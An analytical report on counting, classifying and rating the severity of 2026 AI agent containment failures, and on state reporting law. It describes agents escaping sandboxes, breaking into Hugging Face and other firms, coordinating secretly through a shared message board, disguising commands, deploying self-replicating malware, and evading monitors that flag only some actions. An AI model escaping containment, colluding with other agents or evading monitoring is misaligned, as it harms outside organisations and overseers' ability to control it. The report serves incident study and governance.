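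Cleaning the service could not remove what a model had learned in training. OpenAI found that agents in training sometimes left notes in shared systems as a memory aid. Other agents found the notes, inferred that other agents were present, and began to collaborate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the agents under test more likely to think of a message board.

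OpenAI launched all the agents as part of its own experiments. The agents recruited one another, but on this evidence none started an unauthorised copy of itself, so the entry for self-propagation is "no".

### Whether other kinds of spread belong in the class

That entry may look too lenient for behaviour that spread to about 1,200 agents. In biosafety, a person can catch an infection from a contaminated surface without meeting whoever contaminated it, and doctors still count this as transmission. The package service worked similarly. Stopping the first agents did not make it safe, because later agents could continue what the first ones had started. If the incident record shows no propagation, responders may stop the current runs but forget to clean the shared system.

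A pathogen from a door handle multiplies in its new host, but the notes did not create any agents. OpenAI decided how many agents ran, and it could stop them all by ending its experiments. Ending the original run of a self-propagating agent leaves its copies active on machines the operator may not know about. Putting both kinds of incident in one class would hide whether any copies remained to be found.

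The disagreement depends on whether the agent or the message counts as the pathogen. If it is the agent, the message board transmitted nothing, but if it is the message, the agents are the hosts and the comparison with a contaminated surface is nearly exact. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* cites an earlier experiment in which AI email assistants forwarded a piece of text to one another in their messages, creating more copies of the text but no new assistants.

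The self-propagation class should count agents, because responders need to know how many are running and whether that number can grow. A separate field for contaminated surfaces should list what an agent left behind and who has removed it. Takashita's inventory of one coding agent suggests what to look for. The agent could affect later activity by saving code to a shared repository, changing an outside service, publishing something, sending a message, scheduling its own restart or starting another agent. Only the last creates a second agent. The inventory covers a single session, and the agent classified its own tools, so the list may be incomplete for other systems.

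Agents can also release a program that spreads without them. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of a Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, had to translate a shared program into a different programming language. Their goals conflicted, and they deployed self-replicating malware against one another. The malware copied itself, but the researchers had started all three agents.

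It may make little difference to the owner of an infected computer whether the thing that spreads contains a language model. The possible damage is also large. GovAI's *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* describes a 2025 pilot survey of security experts and forecasters. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage during 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI had made the skills to write elite attacks widely available.

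Malware written by an agent behaves like any other malware after release. It cannot develop a new attack when an owner patches the flaw it exploits, and security teams already have categories and procedures for it. A coder should record the release as external resource use if the program reaches outside systems, and as a breach of task scope if it stays within the test. Self-propagation would apply only if the program carried a harness and could reach a model, because each infected machine could then run another agent.

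## Counting incidents

Most accounts count the break-in at Hugging Face as one incident, but counting agents, actions or message board entries gives far larger numbers. Early reports mentioned one or two agents. After the independent investigation, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) described the attack as much larger than previously believed, although it had ended six weeks earlier. Hugging Face's own analysis, cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*, counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The largest count comes from the message board. Wijk and colleagues received about 1.2 million entries from it, but agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. Reassembled, the entries came to about 63,000 messages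 and 6,000 files, plus a remainder that the investigators could not classify.

### Incidents, runs and actions

AISI's case can be reported as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. A regulator tracking how often something goes wrong needs the number of incidents. Anyone calculating a rate needs the number of runs, and whoever cleans up needs the number of actions.

Organisations also group runs into incidents by different rules. AISI treated all ten runs as one incident because they belonged to one evaluation, though it would probably have reported several if it had counted by victim. Anthropic did count by victim, so four runs that attacked the same company made one incident, and runs that attacked two other organisations made two more. If Anthropic had grouped by cause, it could have reported a single incident, because all the runs stemmed from a misunderstanding with one contractor that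 left the internet reachable.

### Rates and denominators

The actions occurred in ten of AISI's 122 runs (8.2 per cent), but the rate differed widely between models. They occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and in one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which contained both of Sol's actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
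| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

The total depends on how often AISI ran each model. If AISI had run all seven models equally often and each model's rate had stayed the same, the total would have been 3.4 per cent. The ten runs were also not independent, because some agents reused accounts left by an earlier agent.

In July, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 runs had found three incidents, involving six runs. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, or one affected run in 23,500. AISI's rate per run is about 1,900 times as high, but the two figures measure different things.

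AISI repeated one hard challenge, while Anthropic pooled many evaluations of varying difficulty. Some of AISI's prompts also wrongly implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution. All of AISI's agents had internet access, whereas Anthropic's total covers runs in which Claude "could have obtained" it, presumably a much broader group. AISI counted failed attempts, such as the code that a maintainer rejected, but Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to real systems. By Anthropic's standard, perhaps few or none of AISI's ten runs would count. AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading of its 122 runs, but experts could not have read all 141,006 of Anthropic's.

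The developers' classifiers were off in the affected runs at both organisations, so neither rate applies to commercial products. The harness and system prompt (the model's standing instructions) can matter as much as the classifiers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a test, built after the incident, of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt.

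The length of a run matters too. OpenAI found that agents with larger budgets for reasoning were more likely to join the message board. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company. A shorter limit would have ended the run with nothing to report. Epidemiologists handle a similar problem by counting cases per person-year of observation, and laboratories could count incidents per agent-hour. If the risk is a constant *λ* per hour, the chance of at least one incident in a run of *T* hours is

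1 − e^−*λT*^

If the risk of an incident is 0.5 per cent per hour, the chance of at least one is about 5 per cent in a 10-hour run and 16 per cent in a 34-hour run. The shortest and longest runs in Anthropic's cases lasted roughly 10 and 34 hours. In practice, the hourly risk probably rises as an agent runs out of legitimate options, so a laboratory should also publish how long its runs lasted.

### How the cases came to light

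| Case | How it came to light | Time from the act to its discovery |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A network alarm | Three days |
| Hugging Face | The victim's own detection, then an alert at OpenAI | About two days at Hugging Face; nine before OpenAI saw its own part |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | A search of old transcripts | Up to three months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Staff collecting transcripts for METR | About seven months |
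| Other websites used by OpenAI's agents | Outside researchers reading public pages | Up to about four months |

Each method is better at detecting certain kinds of incident. A network alarm catches unusual traffic, but an agent that submits an ordinary web form may not set one off. Victims notice intrusions that disrupt their systems or trigger their defences. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. Outside researchers can find only what agents leave in public.

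Transcript searches can find incidents that went unnoticed, but only if the developer kept the transcripts and looks at the right ones. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. Sampling works well for common behaviour but badly for rare events. If reviewers read a random 5 per cent of runs, they have only a 19 per cent chance of reading at least one of four particular runs. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so the date of discovery depended more on a competitor's announcement than on any alarm.

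In September, outside researchers published several counts of websites that OpenAI's agents had apparently used to exchange messages. A Reuters story carried by Euronext reported at least ten undisclosed sites, and one researcher quoted in it had counted 18. Fortune (2026) reported 12 more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that a group of volunteers had counted at least 14, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these sites held only a few posts. Much of the evidence had not been independently confirmed, and the volunteers could rarely tell which company had run the agents.

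In a reply quoted in PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, OpenAI said its review had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". This statement is compatible with any number of smaller cases, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the researchers' counts.

Overlapping lists can help estimate how many sites nobody has found. Biologists do this with animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If two searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ sites, and *m* sites are on both lists, the estimated total is

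*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one group lists 14 sites, another lists 18, and nine are on both lists. Together they have found 23 different sites, and the estimated total is 28, so about five remain undiscovered. The formula assumes that the groups search independently and that every site is equally easy to find. If both groups search for the same phrases, they will miss the same sites and the estimate will be too low.

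### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident because it relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they overlooked a set. Anthropic widened the search only after finding that incident. The wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, including everything from its team for high-risk testing, training environments, logs of helper agents and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed.

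The wide search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, which is evidence that Anthropic had not overlooked other incidents as serious. Anthropic knew about all four before the search, although The Next Web reported that finding them had required scanning 481 million transcripts.

The scan also shows how a denominator can mislead. The four incidents involved seven runs, and seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The figures published in July gave one in 23,500. The models' behaviour had not changed since then, but the new total includes a huge number of transcripts from work in which an intrusion was never likely. A useful denominator would include only runs in which the agent could reach an outside system.

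### What a search with no hits can show

A search that finds nothing still limits how common a behaviour can be. If *n* independent runs contain no cases, the true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. For 3,000 runs the limit is one in 1,000. This assumes that the search would recognise every case. If it catches only a share *s* of them, the limit rises to

3 / (*s* × *n*)

A search that catches one case in ten can therefore rule out only rates above 1 per cent in the same 3,000 runs.

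To estimate *s*, investigators can test the search on cases they already know about. Anthropic's wide search found all four known cases, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. A search that caught only 47 per cent of cases would find four out of four about one time in 20. Known cases may also be easier to find than unknown ones, since somebody has already found them. Laboratories could get a larger sample by planting invented incidents in their logs and counting how many the search finds.

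The severity threshold also limits the result, because the absence of other serious intrusions did not rule out other unauthorised actions. A month after publishing its September assessment, Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip, some of which dated from before the search.

Some gaps arise because nobody thought to look in a particular place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review of misuse by people rather than containment failures. The review flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A headline about 1,197 high-risk chats would have been accurate but badly misleading. Anthropic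 nevertheless wrote that finding contractors' chats had run without its bioweapon filters made it think similar undiscovered problems were more likely. It also corrected its previous risk report, which had not covered the contractors' platform.

Investigators can check their coverage by starting from a different record. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They found nearly all the transcripts, though many lacked small parts. The team used about $400,000 worth of AI credits provided by OpenAI in six days, and a small laboratory could not easily pay for a comparable review.

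### How far classifiers agree

Two entries in the OECD's public monitor show how the same events can be labelled differently. *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security*, which covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot, is labelled "AI Incident". *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, which covers OpenAI and Anthropic, is labelled "AI Hazard", even though its summary describes the hacking of outside companies and the resulting security breaches. According to the accompanying explanation, the article describes "no realized harm or incident" and centres on warnings about future AI.

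The OECD does not present these automated labels as its official view. They seem to depend on the emphasis of the news coverage, so the same intrusion can be labelled an incident in a report about the victim and a hazard in a report about Congress. Adding up the monitor's entries would also count OpenAI and Anthropic twice. Two entries are too few to show how often labels conflict, but they justify checking a sample by hand before using the totals.

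In a larger comparison, Anthropic tested two of its own monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents. One, built for its coding product, blocks dangerous actions before they happen. The other scans transcripts afterwards, mainly for sabotage.

| Run | Actions the live monitor would have blocked | Actions the later review would have flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% |
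| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Enough to flag the incident, but probably only because the model acknowledged the harm |

The monitors roughly agree about Opus 4.7 and disagree completely about Mythos 5. The monitors' different purposes explain part of this disagreement. But when Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the later review flagged about 50 per cent instead of 1 per cent. A count based on that monitor therefore depends heavily on whether it is shown the model's reasoning. Anthropic advises more caution about absolute rates from a single classifier than about comparisons between conditions.

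Anthropic reports that its researchers also sometimes disagreed about what a model believed and what the evidence meant. Its human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer.

The usual way to measure agreement is to have two coders classify the same events separately. The percentage on which they agree can be deceptive for rare classes. Suppose each coder marks 10 of 100 events as sandbox circumvention, but only five events are on both lists. They agree on 90 events, the five they both marked and the 85 they both left out. Two coders marking 10 events each at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

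*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the 90 per cent agreement is mediocre. The proposed four-class scheme still needs this test, with a separate kappa for each class and for the way out. Coders would probably agree more on whether weights left a developer's custody than on whether an agent exceeded its permission.

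### A minimum record

To make counts comparable, laboratories need to publish a few facts about the search and the test conditions along with the class of each event. The table gives this information for AISI and for Anthropic's four incidents.

| Field | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, and the rule for grouping them | 1, by evaluation | 4, by victim |
| Runs involved | 10 | 7 |
| Runs searched | 122 | 141,006 at first, then a set that the first search had missed |
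| Length of the affected runs | To be added | Roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work |
| Models involved | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an internal research model |
| Internet access | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
| Developers' classifiers | Off | Off |
| Threshold for counting | Any distinct action beyond the test's scope | Unauthorised access to real systems |
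| First act and discovery | 25 July; 28 July | January; July for three incidents and August for the fourth |
| Method of discovery | Network alarm, then a review of all runs | Transcript search |
| Known cases that the search found again | To be added | 4 of 4, in the wider search |
| Agreement between two coders | To be added | To be added |

The record should also give the number of runs in which an agent could have reached an outside system, alongside the number searched. When an incident involves several models, the record should give both totals for each model, as AISI's figures allow for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Laboratories should file the same record when a search finds nothing. Otherwise, published rates would come only from laboratories that had found something, making containment failures look more common than they are.

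## Rating severity

A count gives a rejected code change the same weight as a break-in at a company's production systems. To tell them apart, somebody has to rate how serious each event was, and there are three main ways to do it:

- Harm done: what the event cost people and organisations.
- Barriers lost and remaining: which safeguards failed, and how many still stood between the agent and serious harm.
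- Plausible consequences: what would have followed if one more thing had gone wrong.

Suppose an agent steals an administrator's password at a hospital, and its run then reaches its time limit. The harm is slight because the hospital only has to replace the password. But no barrier was left, so the agent could have switched off the hospital's records system next.

Even rating the harm itself takes judgement. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) labels the event an "AI incident" because, according to its automated explanation, the attack disrupted critical infrastructure. Many people would not put Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in the same category as a power grid.

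### Hazard and exposure in biosafety

Biosafety rules consider both the hazard of the organism and the type of exposure. The current NIH Guidelines require immediate notice of overt exposures at BSL-2 and of overt or potential exposures at BSL-3, so they require less evidence of contact when the organism is more dangerous. The decision does not depend on illness, because the notice is due before anyone knows whether the worker will fall ill.

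A similar grid for AI would combine what the agent can do with what it reached. A weak model that may have reached a company's database would rank below a strong one that definitely did. What the agent can do is difficult to rate, because an AI laboratory has to estimate a new model's hazard from tests, whereas doctors know how dangerous a pathogen is from earlier patients. The hazard also depends on the software around the model, as OpenAI found when it tested ChatGPT's usual harness.

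### The nuclear scale

The nuclear industry rates harm, barriers and safety margins separately. In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency convened experts to develop the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) puts a single death from radiation at Level 4, the 1979 Three Mile Island accident at Level 5 and Chernobyl at Level 7.

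Raters consider three areas, and the highest result becomes the rating:

- People and the environment covers radiation doses and releases. For accidents, raters use the amount of material released, because a prompt evacuation can keep doses low even when the accident is severe.
- Radiological barriers and controls covers damage inside a large facility, such as a melted reactor core, even if the containment building keeps everything in.
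- Defence in depth covers lost safety margins when nothing harmful has happened.

When rating defence in depth at most facilities other than running reactors, raters first identify the worst accident the operation could cause if every safeguard failed. They then count the independent safety layers that remain.

| Independent layers remaining | Worst case is Level 5–7 | Worst case is Level 3–4 | Worst case is Level 1–2 |
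|---|---|---|---|
| More than three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Two warning instruments that work through the same switch count as one layer. Raters can add a level if one cause disabled several safeguards, if procedures were inadequate, or if the operator failed to learn from an earlier event. However, a defence-in-depth rating never goes above Level 3, so an event without consequences cannot outrank an accident.

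The manual's worked examples include a power station where ice blocked the cooling-water intake. For about an hour, one reactor ran without any of the station's auxiliary generators, so a failure of the outside grid would have left it without essential power. The grid connection failed shortly afterwards, but by then two of the four generators were back in service. The event rates Level 3, although nobody received a dose and nothing leaked.

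### Eight criteria for escalation

The framework that Gomez and colleagues tested in April 2026 sorts incidents by the international response they need, using eight criteria in sequence:

1. Causation: did an AI system help cause the event?
2. Scope: do existing rules exclude it, for example because it was military?
3. Immediate escalation: did an AI assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did weights leave custody, or did the developer lose control?
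4. Pattern: does the event share a root cause with others in a set period?
5. Harm: what kind of harm occurred, and was it severe (Level 4) or catastrophic (Level 5)?
6. Spread: does containing it take international coordination?
7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly averted incident expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

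A "yes" to the third question leads straight to escalation, even without confirmed harm. Otherwise, an event normally has to combine severe harm with international spread to be escalated. A near miss that reveals a wider weakness leads to an alert, and the remaining events need no international response. The framework draws on all three ways of rating. Its fifth criterion concerns harm, its third includes the loss of a barrier around the weights, and its eighth concerns what could have happened.

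Five of the ten test incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no response. One alert concerned the incident closest to AISI's case, in which a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution.

The tests also showed that the harm scale has no rule for combining scores across categories. Mass-produced sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots each scored Level 3 in several categories but Level 4 in none. Gomez and colleagues still escalated both after grouping related cases, which suggests that they relied on judgement rather than the scale's descriptions. An agent that caused moderate data loss, moderate expense and moderate deception could present the same problem.

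Whether a containment failure goes straight to international escalation can depend on the meaning of "loss of developer control". OpenAI's agents were back on the internet for 11 days in July before staff began stopping the runs. On a broad reading, the company had lost control of them, and the case would qualify. On a narrow reading, developers lose control only when they can no longer stop an agent, and OpenAI could stop its runs once it decided to. The broad reading could trigger escalation for nearly every sandbox escape, while the narrow one could delay escalation until intervention had already failed.

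Gomez and colleagues deliberately left out of their severity rating how long an event goes undetected, which they treat as a property of the monitoring. An INES rater can count a reliable alarm as a safety layer. A nuclear-style rating would therefore give more weight to the seven months before Anthropic found its fourth incident, since they show that this layer was missing.

### Classes based on the response

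In May 2026, Gruetzemacher proposed three severity classes, based on how drastic a response an incident merits:

| Class | Response that the incident merits |
|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to the shutdown of a single facility |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including electric power |

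A Class 2 response could itself be a catastrophe, because it could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would use it only against even worse threats, and only after very thorough verification.

He rates an AI that is working against human control by how capable it is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. A highly capable system that has just escaped is in a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when it still depends on computers that responders can identify. A less capable system at the same stage is only a "nuisance rogue". For accidents, he replaces capability with how fast events unfold and how tightly the systems are connected.

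These classes would barely distinguish the 2026 incidents from one another. Developers ended the incidents by stopping their own runs, so Class 0 measures were enough. Stix and colleagues would probably put all of the incidents in their lowest category, deviation.

Basing severity on the response can also overstate it, because authorities may take more precautions than a release turns out to justify. The IAEA tells raters not to infer a level from the emergency measures for this reason. Gruetzemacher partly avoids the problem by rating incidents by the response they merit, whatever the authorities actually did. But better defences could still move an identical agent into a lower class, because responders would need less drastic measures to stop it.

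AI laboratories are starting to set their own severity levels. OpenAI plans escalation triggers that depend on severity, and its thresholds for training will separate problems that need immediate containment from those that staff can correct during the run or before the next one. A year earlier, the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

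### Four incidents rated in three ways

The scores in this example run from 0 to 3. They are the author's illustration, and no authority has adopted them. Barrier scores follow the INES column for the most hazardous facilities. Plausible consequences are scored on the same scale as harm, assuming only one further failure or action. That limit is adapted from the IAEA's rule for its highest defence-in-depth ratings.

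| Score | Harm done, or plausible consequences | Barriers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No known harm to outsiders | More than three |
| 1 | Limited loss at one organisation | Three |
| 2 | Extensive intrusion at one organisation, or limited loss at several | Two |
| 3 | Serious harm to people, or extensive damage at many organisations | One or none |

For Claude Mythos Preview, the table rates the unrequested public postings, since a tester had asked for the escape itself.

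| Case | Harm done | Barriers | Plausible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 2: they ran code on 41 production workers and copied four private repositories | 3: they got past the sandbox, the network controls and Hugging Face's defences | 3: they could have altered files that many organisations download |
| Mythos 5's package on PyPI | 1: it obtained one security firm's credentials and entered its database | 3: network isolation was missing, and nobody was watching the run | 2: several ordinary companies could have installed the package |
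| AISI's agents on GitHub | 0: AISI found no resulting harm | 3: only the caution of people outside remained | 2–3: one approval would have put malicious code into a public project |
| Mythos Preview's postings | 0: no known victim | 2: the sandbox had failed, but the researcher running the test and the separate protection of internal systems remained | 1: a reader could have used the method on another organisation's sandbox |
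| Order, most severe first | OpenAI, PyPI, then AISI and Mythos Preview tied | OpenAI, PyPI and AISI tied, then Mythos Preview | OpenAI, AISI, PyPI, Mythos Preview; AISI could tie with OpenAI or PyPI |

The rank of AISI's case changes the most from one measure to another. It ties for last on harm and for first on barriers, and it probably ranks above the PyPI package on plausible consequences. The package was meant for a fictional company's machines, so few real companies had a reason to install it. In AISI's case, if the public project had accepted the code, it would have reached everyone who installed the next version. The range of 2 to 3 reflects uncertainty about how many people would have installed it.

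OpenAI's case ranks first or ties for first in every column. According to OpenAI, its agents had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials that let them read and change files, which supports the high score for plausible consequences. The harm also went beyond one company. Axios notes that the agents got into a customer's environment at the cloud provider Modal Labs and a user's account on another service.

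Some of these scores could easily change. A stricter rater might not count the researcher in the Mythos Preview test as a barrier, since an agent can post faster than a person can react. All four cases would then score 3 for barriers.

### Is potential severity too speculative?

One objection to rating potential severity is that the last column lists only things that did not happen. A laboratory can argue for a lower score by calling the next step unlikely, and a critic can argue for a higher one by imagining a worse step. Nuclear raters can limit potential severity by the amount of radioactive material present. A small research reactor, for example, contains too little for an accident above Level 4, even if every safeguard fails. There is no comparable physical limit on what an agent with internet access might do.

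The IAEA's method reduces the guesswork by having raters consider how many more failures an accident would have needed. When staff find a defect, raters assess the event as though the part had broken, then lower the rating according to how likely a break was. In one of the manual's examples, staff found a very small leak in an emergency cooling pipe. A complete break would have rated up to Level 2, and the raters took off one level because the pipe had only leaked. They then added a level because the other emergency lines had similar defects, so the final rating was Level 2.

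Counting barriers is less reliable for AI agents. The IAEA expects a safety layer to fail roughly once in every 100 times that the plant needs it. During training, Mythos Preview got past its network restrictions in about one attempt in five. If three such barriers failed independently, an agent would get past all of them in

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8 per cent of attempts. It would therefore take about three of these barriers to equal one nuclear safety layer.

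The barriers' independence is also doubtful. OpenAI's package service gave agents a way around both the sandbox and the outbound network controls, and the IAEA warns raters that several layers relying on one support system may amount to only one layer. Its manual also excludes malicious acts from the scale. An agent that searches for weak points may have no malicious intent, but the way it tests barriers is closer to an intrusion than to an equipment failure. Raters should therefore count an AI barrier only if testers have let capable agents try to defeat it.

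With those limits, a score for plausible consequences is still an estimate, but other people can see which further failure the rater assumed and argue about that assumption.

### Do harm scores reward luck?

AISI's harm score is 0 largely because a maintainer recognised malicious code. If a less careful maintainer had approved the code, the score might have been 2 or 3, even though AISI's precautions and its agents' behaviour would have been the same. An operator judged only by harm would have little reason to fix a weakness until it caused harm.

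Harm scores can also make an event look smaller because the victim responded well. Hugging Face detected its intruders and replaced credentials, which limited what anyone could do with the stolen copies. Raters could follow the IAEA, which uses releases instead of doses, and score what the agent obtained, such as data, accounts and control of machines, without subtracting what the victim later repaired.

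There is still a good case for giving actual harm priority. Outsiders can often verify it, and people who have lost data or money may reasonably object if a near miss ranks above their loss. Taking the highest score in each row of the example would give AISI, which found no harm, the same rating as OpenAI. INES avoids this by capping scores for defence in depth. An AI scale could likewise rank every harmless event below every seriously harmful one, and order the harmless events by the barriers that remained.

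### One number or several

A rating of 3 does not identify what failed, since a defeated sandbox, an open path and a stolen model could all receive it. Even within INES, accidents with the same rating can have very different consequences. Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima accident are both rated Level 7. *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (IAEA, 2014) explains that ratings at the top levels depend on the amount of radioactive material released, not on the wind, the number of people nearby or the success of protective measures.

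The simplest answer is to publish the class with a separate score for each dimension. AISI's entry would read "external resource use; harm 0, barriers 3, plausible consequences 2–3". An engineer could see that the barriers need attention, and the owner of an affected system could see that AISI had found no damage.

Separate scores are harder to communicate, however. The IAEA designed INES mainly to inform the public and the press, who can remember one number more easily than three. Journalists given three scores might report only the highest. A laboratory that publishes an overall number should at least state how it combined the scores. The IAEA also advises against using ratings to compare facilities or countries, partly because they differ in how they report minor events. The same caution applies to AI laboratories, which put very different amounts of effort into searching their transcripts.

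Early ratings should allow for revision. In the first days at Fukushima, the loss of cooling clearly justified Level 3 for defence in depth. But nobody knew how far the cores had melted or how much radioactive material had escaped, so the overall rating could have been anything from 3 to 7. The IAEA suggests rating such an event "at least Level 3", and "at least Level 5" once it is clear that a core has melted.

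Hugging Face could have used similar wording on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. It could have rated the harm as "at least 2" and left the operator's barriers unrated. OpenAI could have supplied the barrier rating five days later, when it disclosed its part.

Frequent changes to a rating can give the impression that nobody understands the situation or has it under control. The IAEA therefore recommends issuing a final rating only when the responsible authority is confident that it will not change. For AI incidents, that may take months, since investigators can find new victims or correct their account of the agent's route long after the run ends. A provisional rating should be dated and list the evidence that could change it.

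## Which failures must be reported

The break-in at Hugging Face ranked first or tied for first on every measure of severity in the last example, yet the California office that receives AI incident reports told lawmakers that OpenAI did not have to report it. Severity ratings have no legal force. Each law has its own reporting trigger, and those in American state law depend mostly on injury or death.

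### One definition in three states

The first of these state laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The term covers four kinds of event:

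- Weights: someone or something accesses, changes or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

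A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

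SB 53's whistleblower rules use a second, slightly wider definition, under which a theft of weights that only damages property also counts. Gomez and colleagues described this wider version when they criticised the law for waiting until a theft had caused harm. The reporting duty is narrower, so if a criminal gang used stolen weights to wipe a company's records, the weights clause would not require a report unless somebody was physically hurt.

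New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition as California's law, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for the legal research institute LawAI. The main difference is the reporting deadline. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The other two laws allow 72 hours and take effect at the beginning of 2027 (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

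The report can be very short. Cal OES's reporting system must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so Hugging Face could have filed a report. Cal OES must review reports from developers but may ignore those from the public.

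### The Hugging Face intrusion under state law

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena had been less certain in July. They ruled out the clauses on weights, catastrophe and loss of control because nobody had been hurt and the financial damage was limited. That left the deception clause, which applies only if all its conditions are met.

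It was arguable whether the agents had used deception. They had got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they could also be seen as having just used every means available. In July, nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues have since strengthened the evidence by finding that some agents disguised their commands or output. However, all their examples were small tests, and the law covers only deception that serves to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

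Arnold and Llerena thought "materially increased catastrophic risk" would be the hardest condition to meet. The intrusion arguably met it, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. But the definition also requires a material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and a break-in in which one company lost some credentials and four code repositories falls far short of that. Almost any gain in hacking ability increases the risk a little, and the law does not define how much is material.

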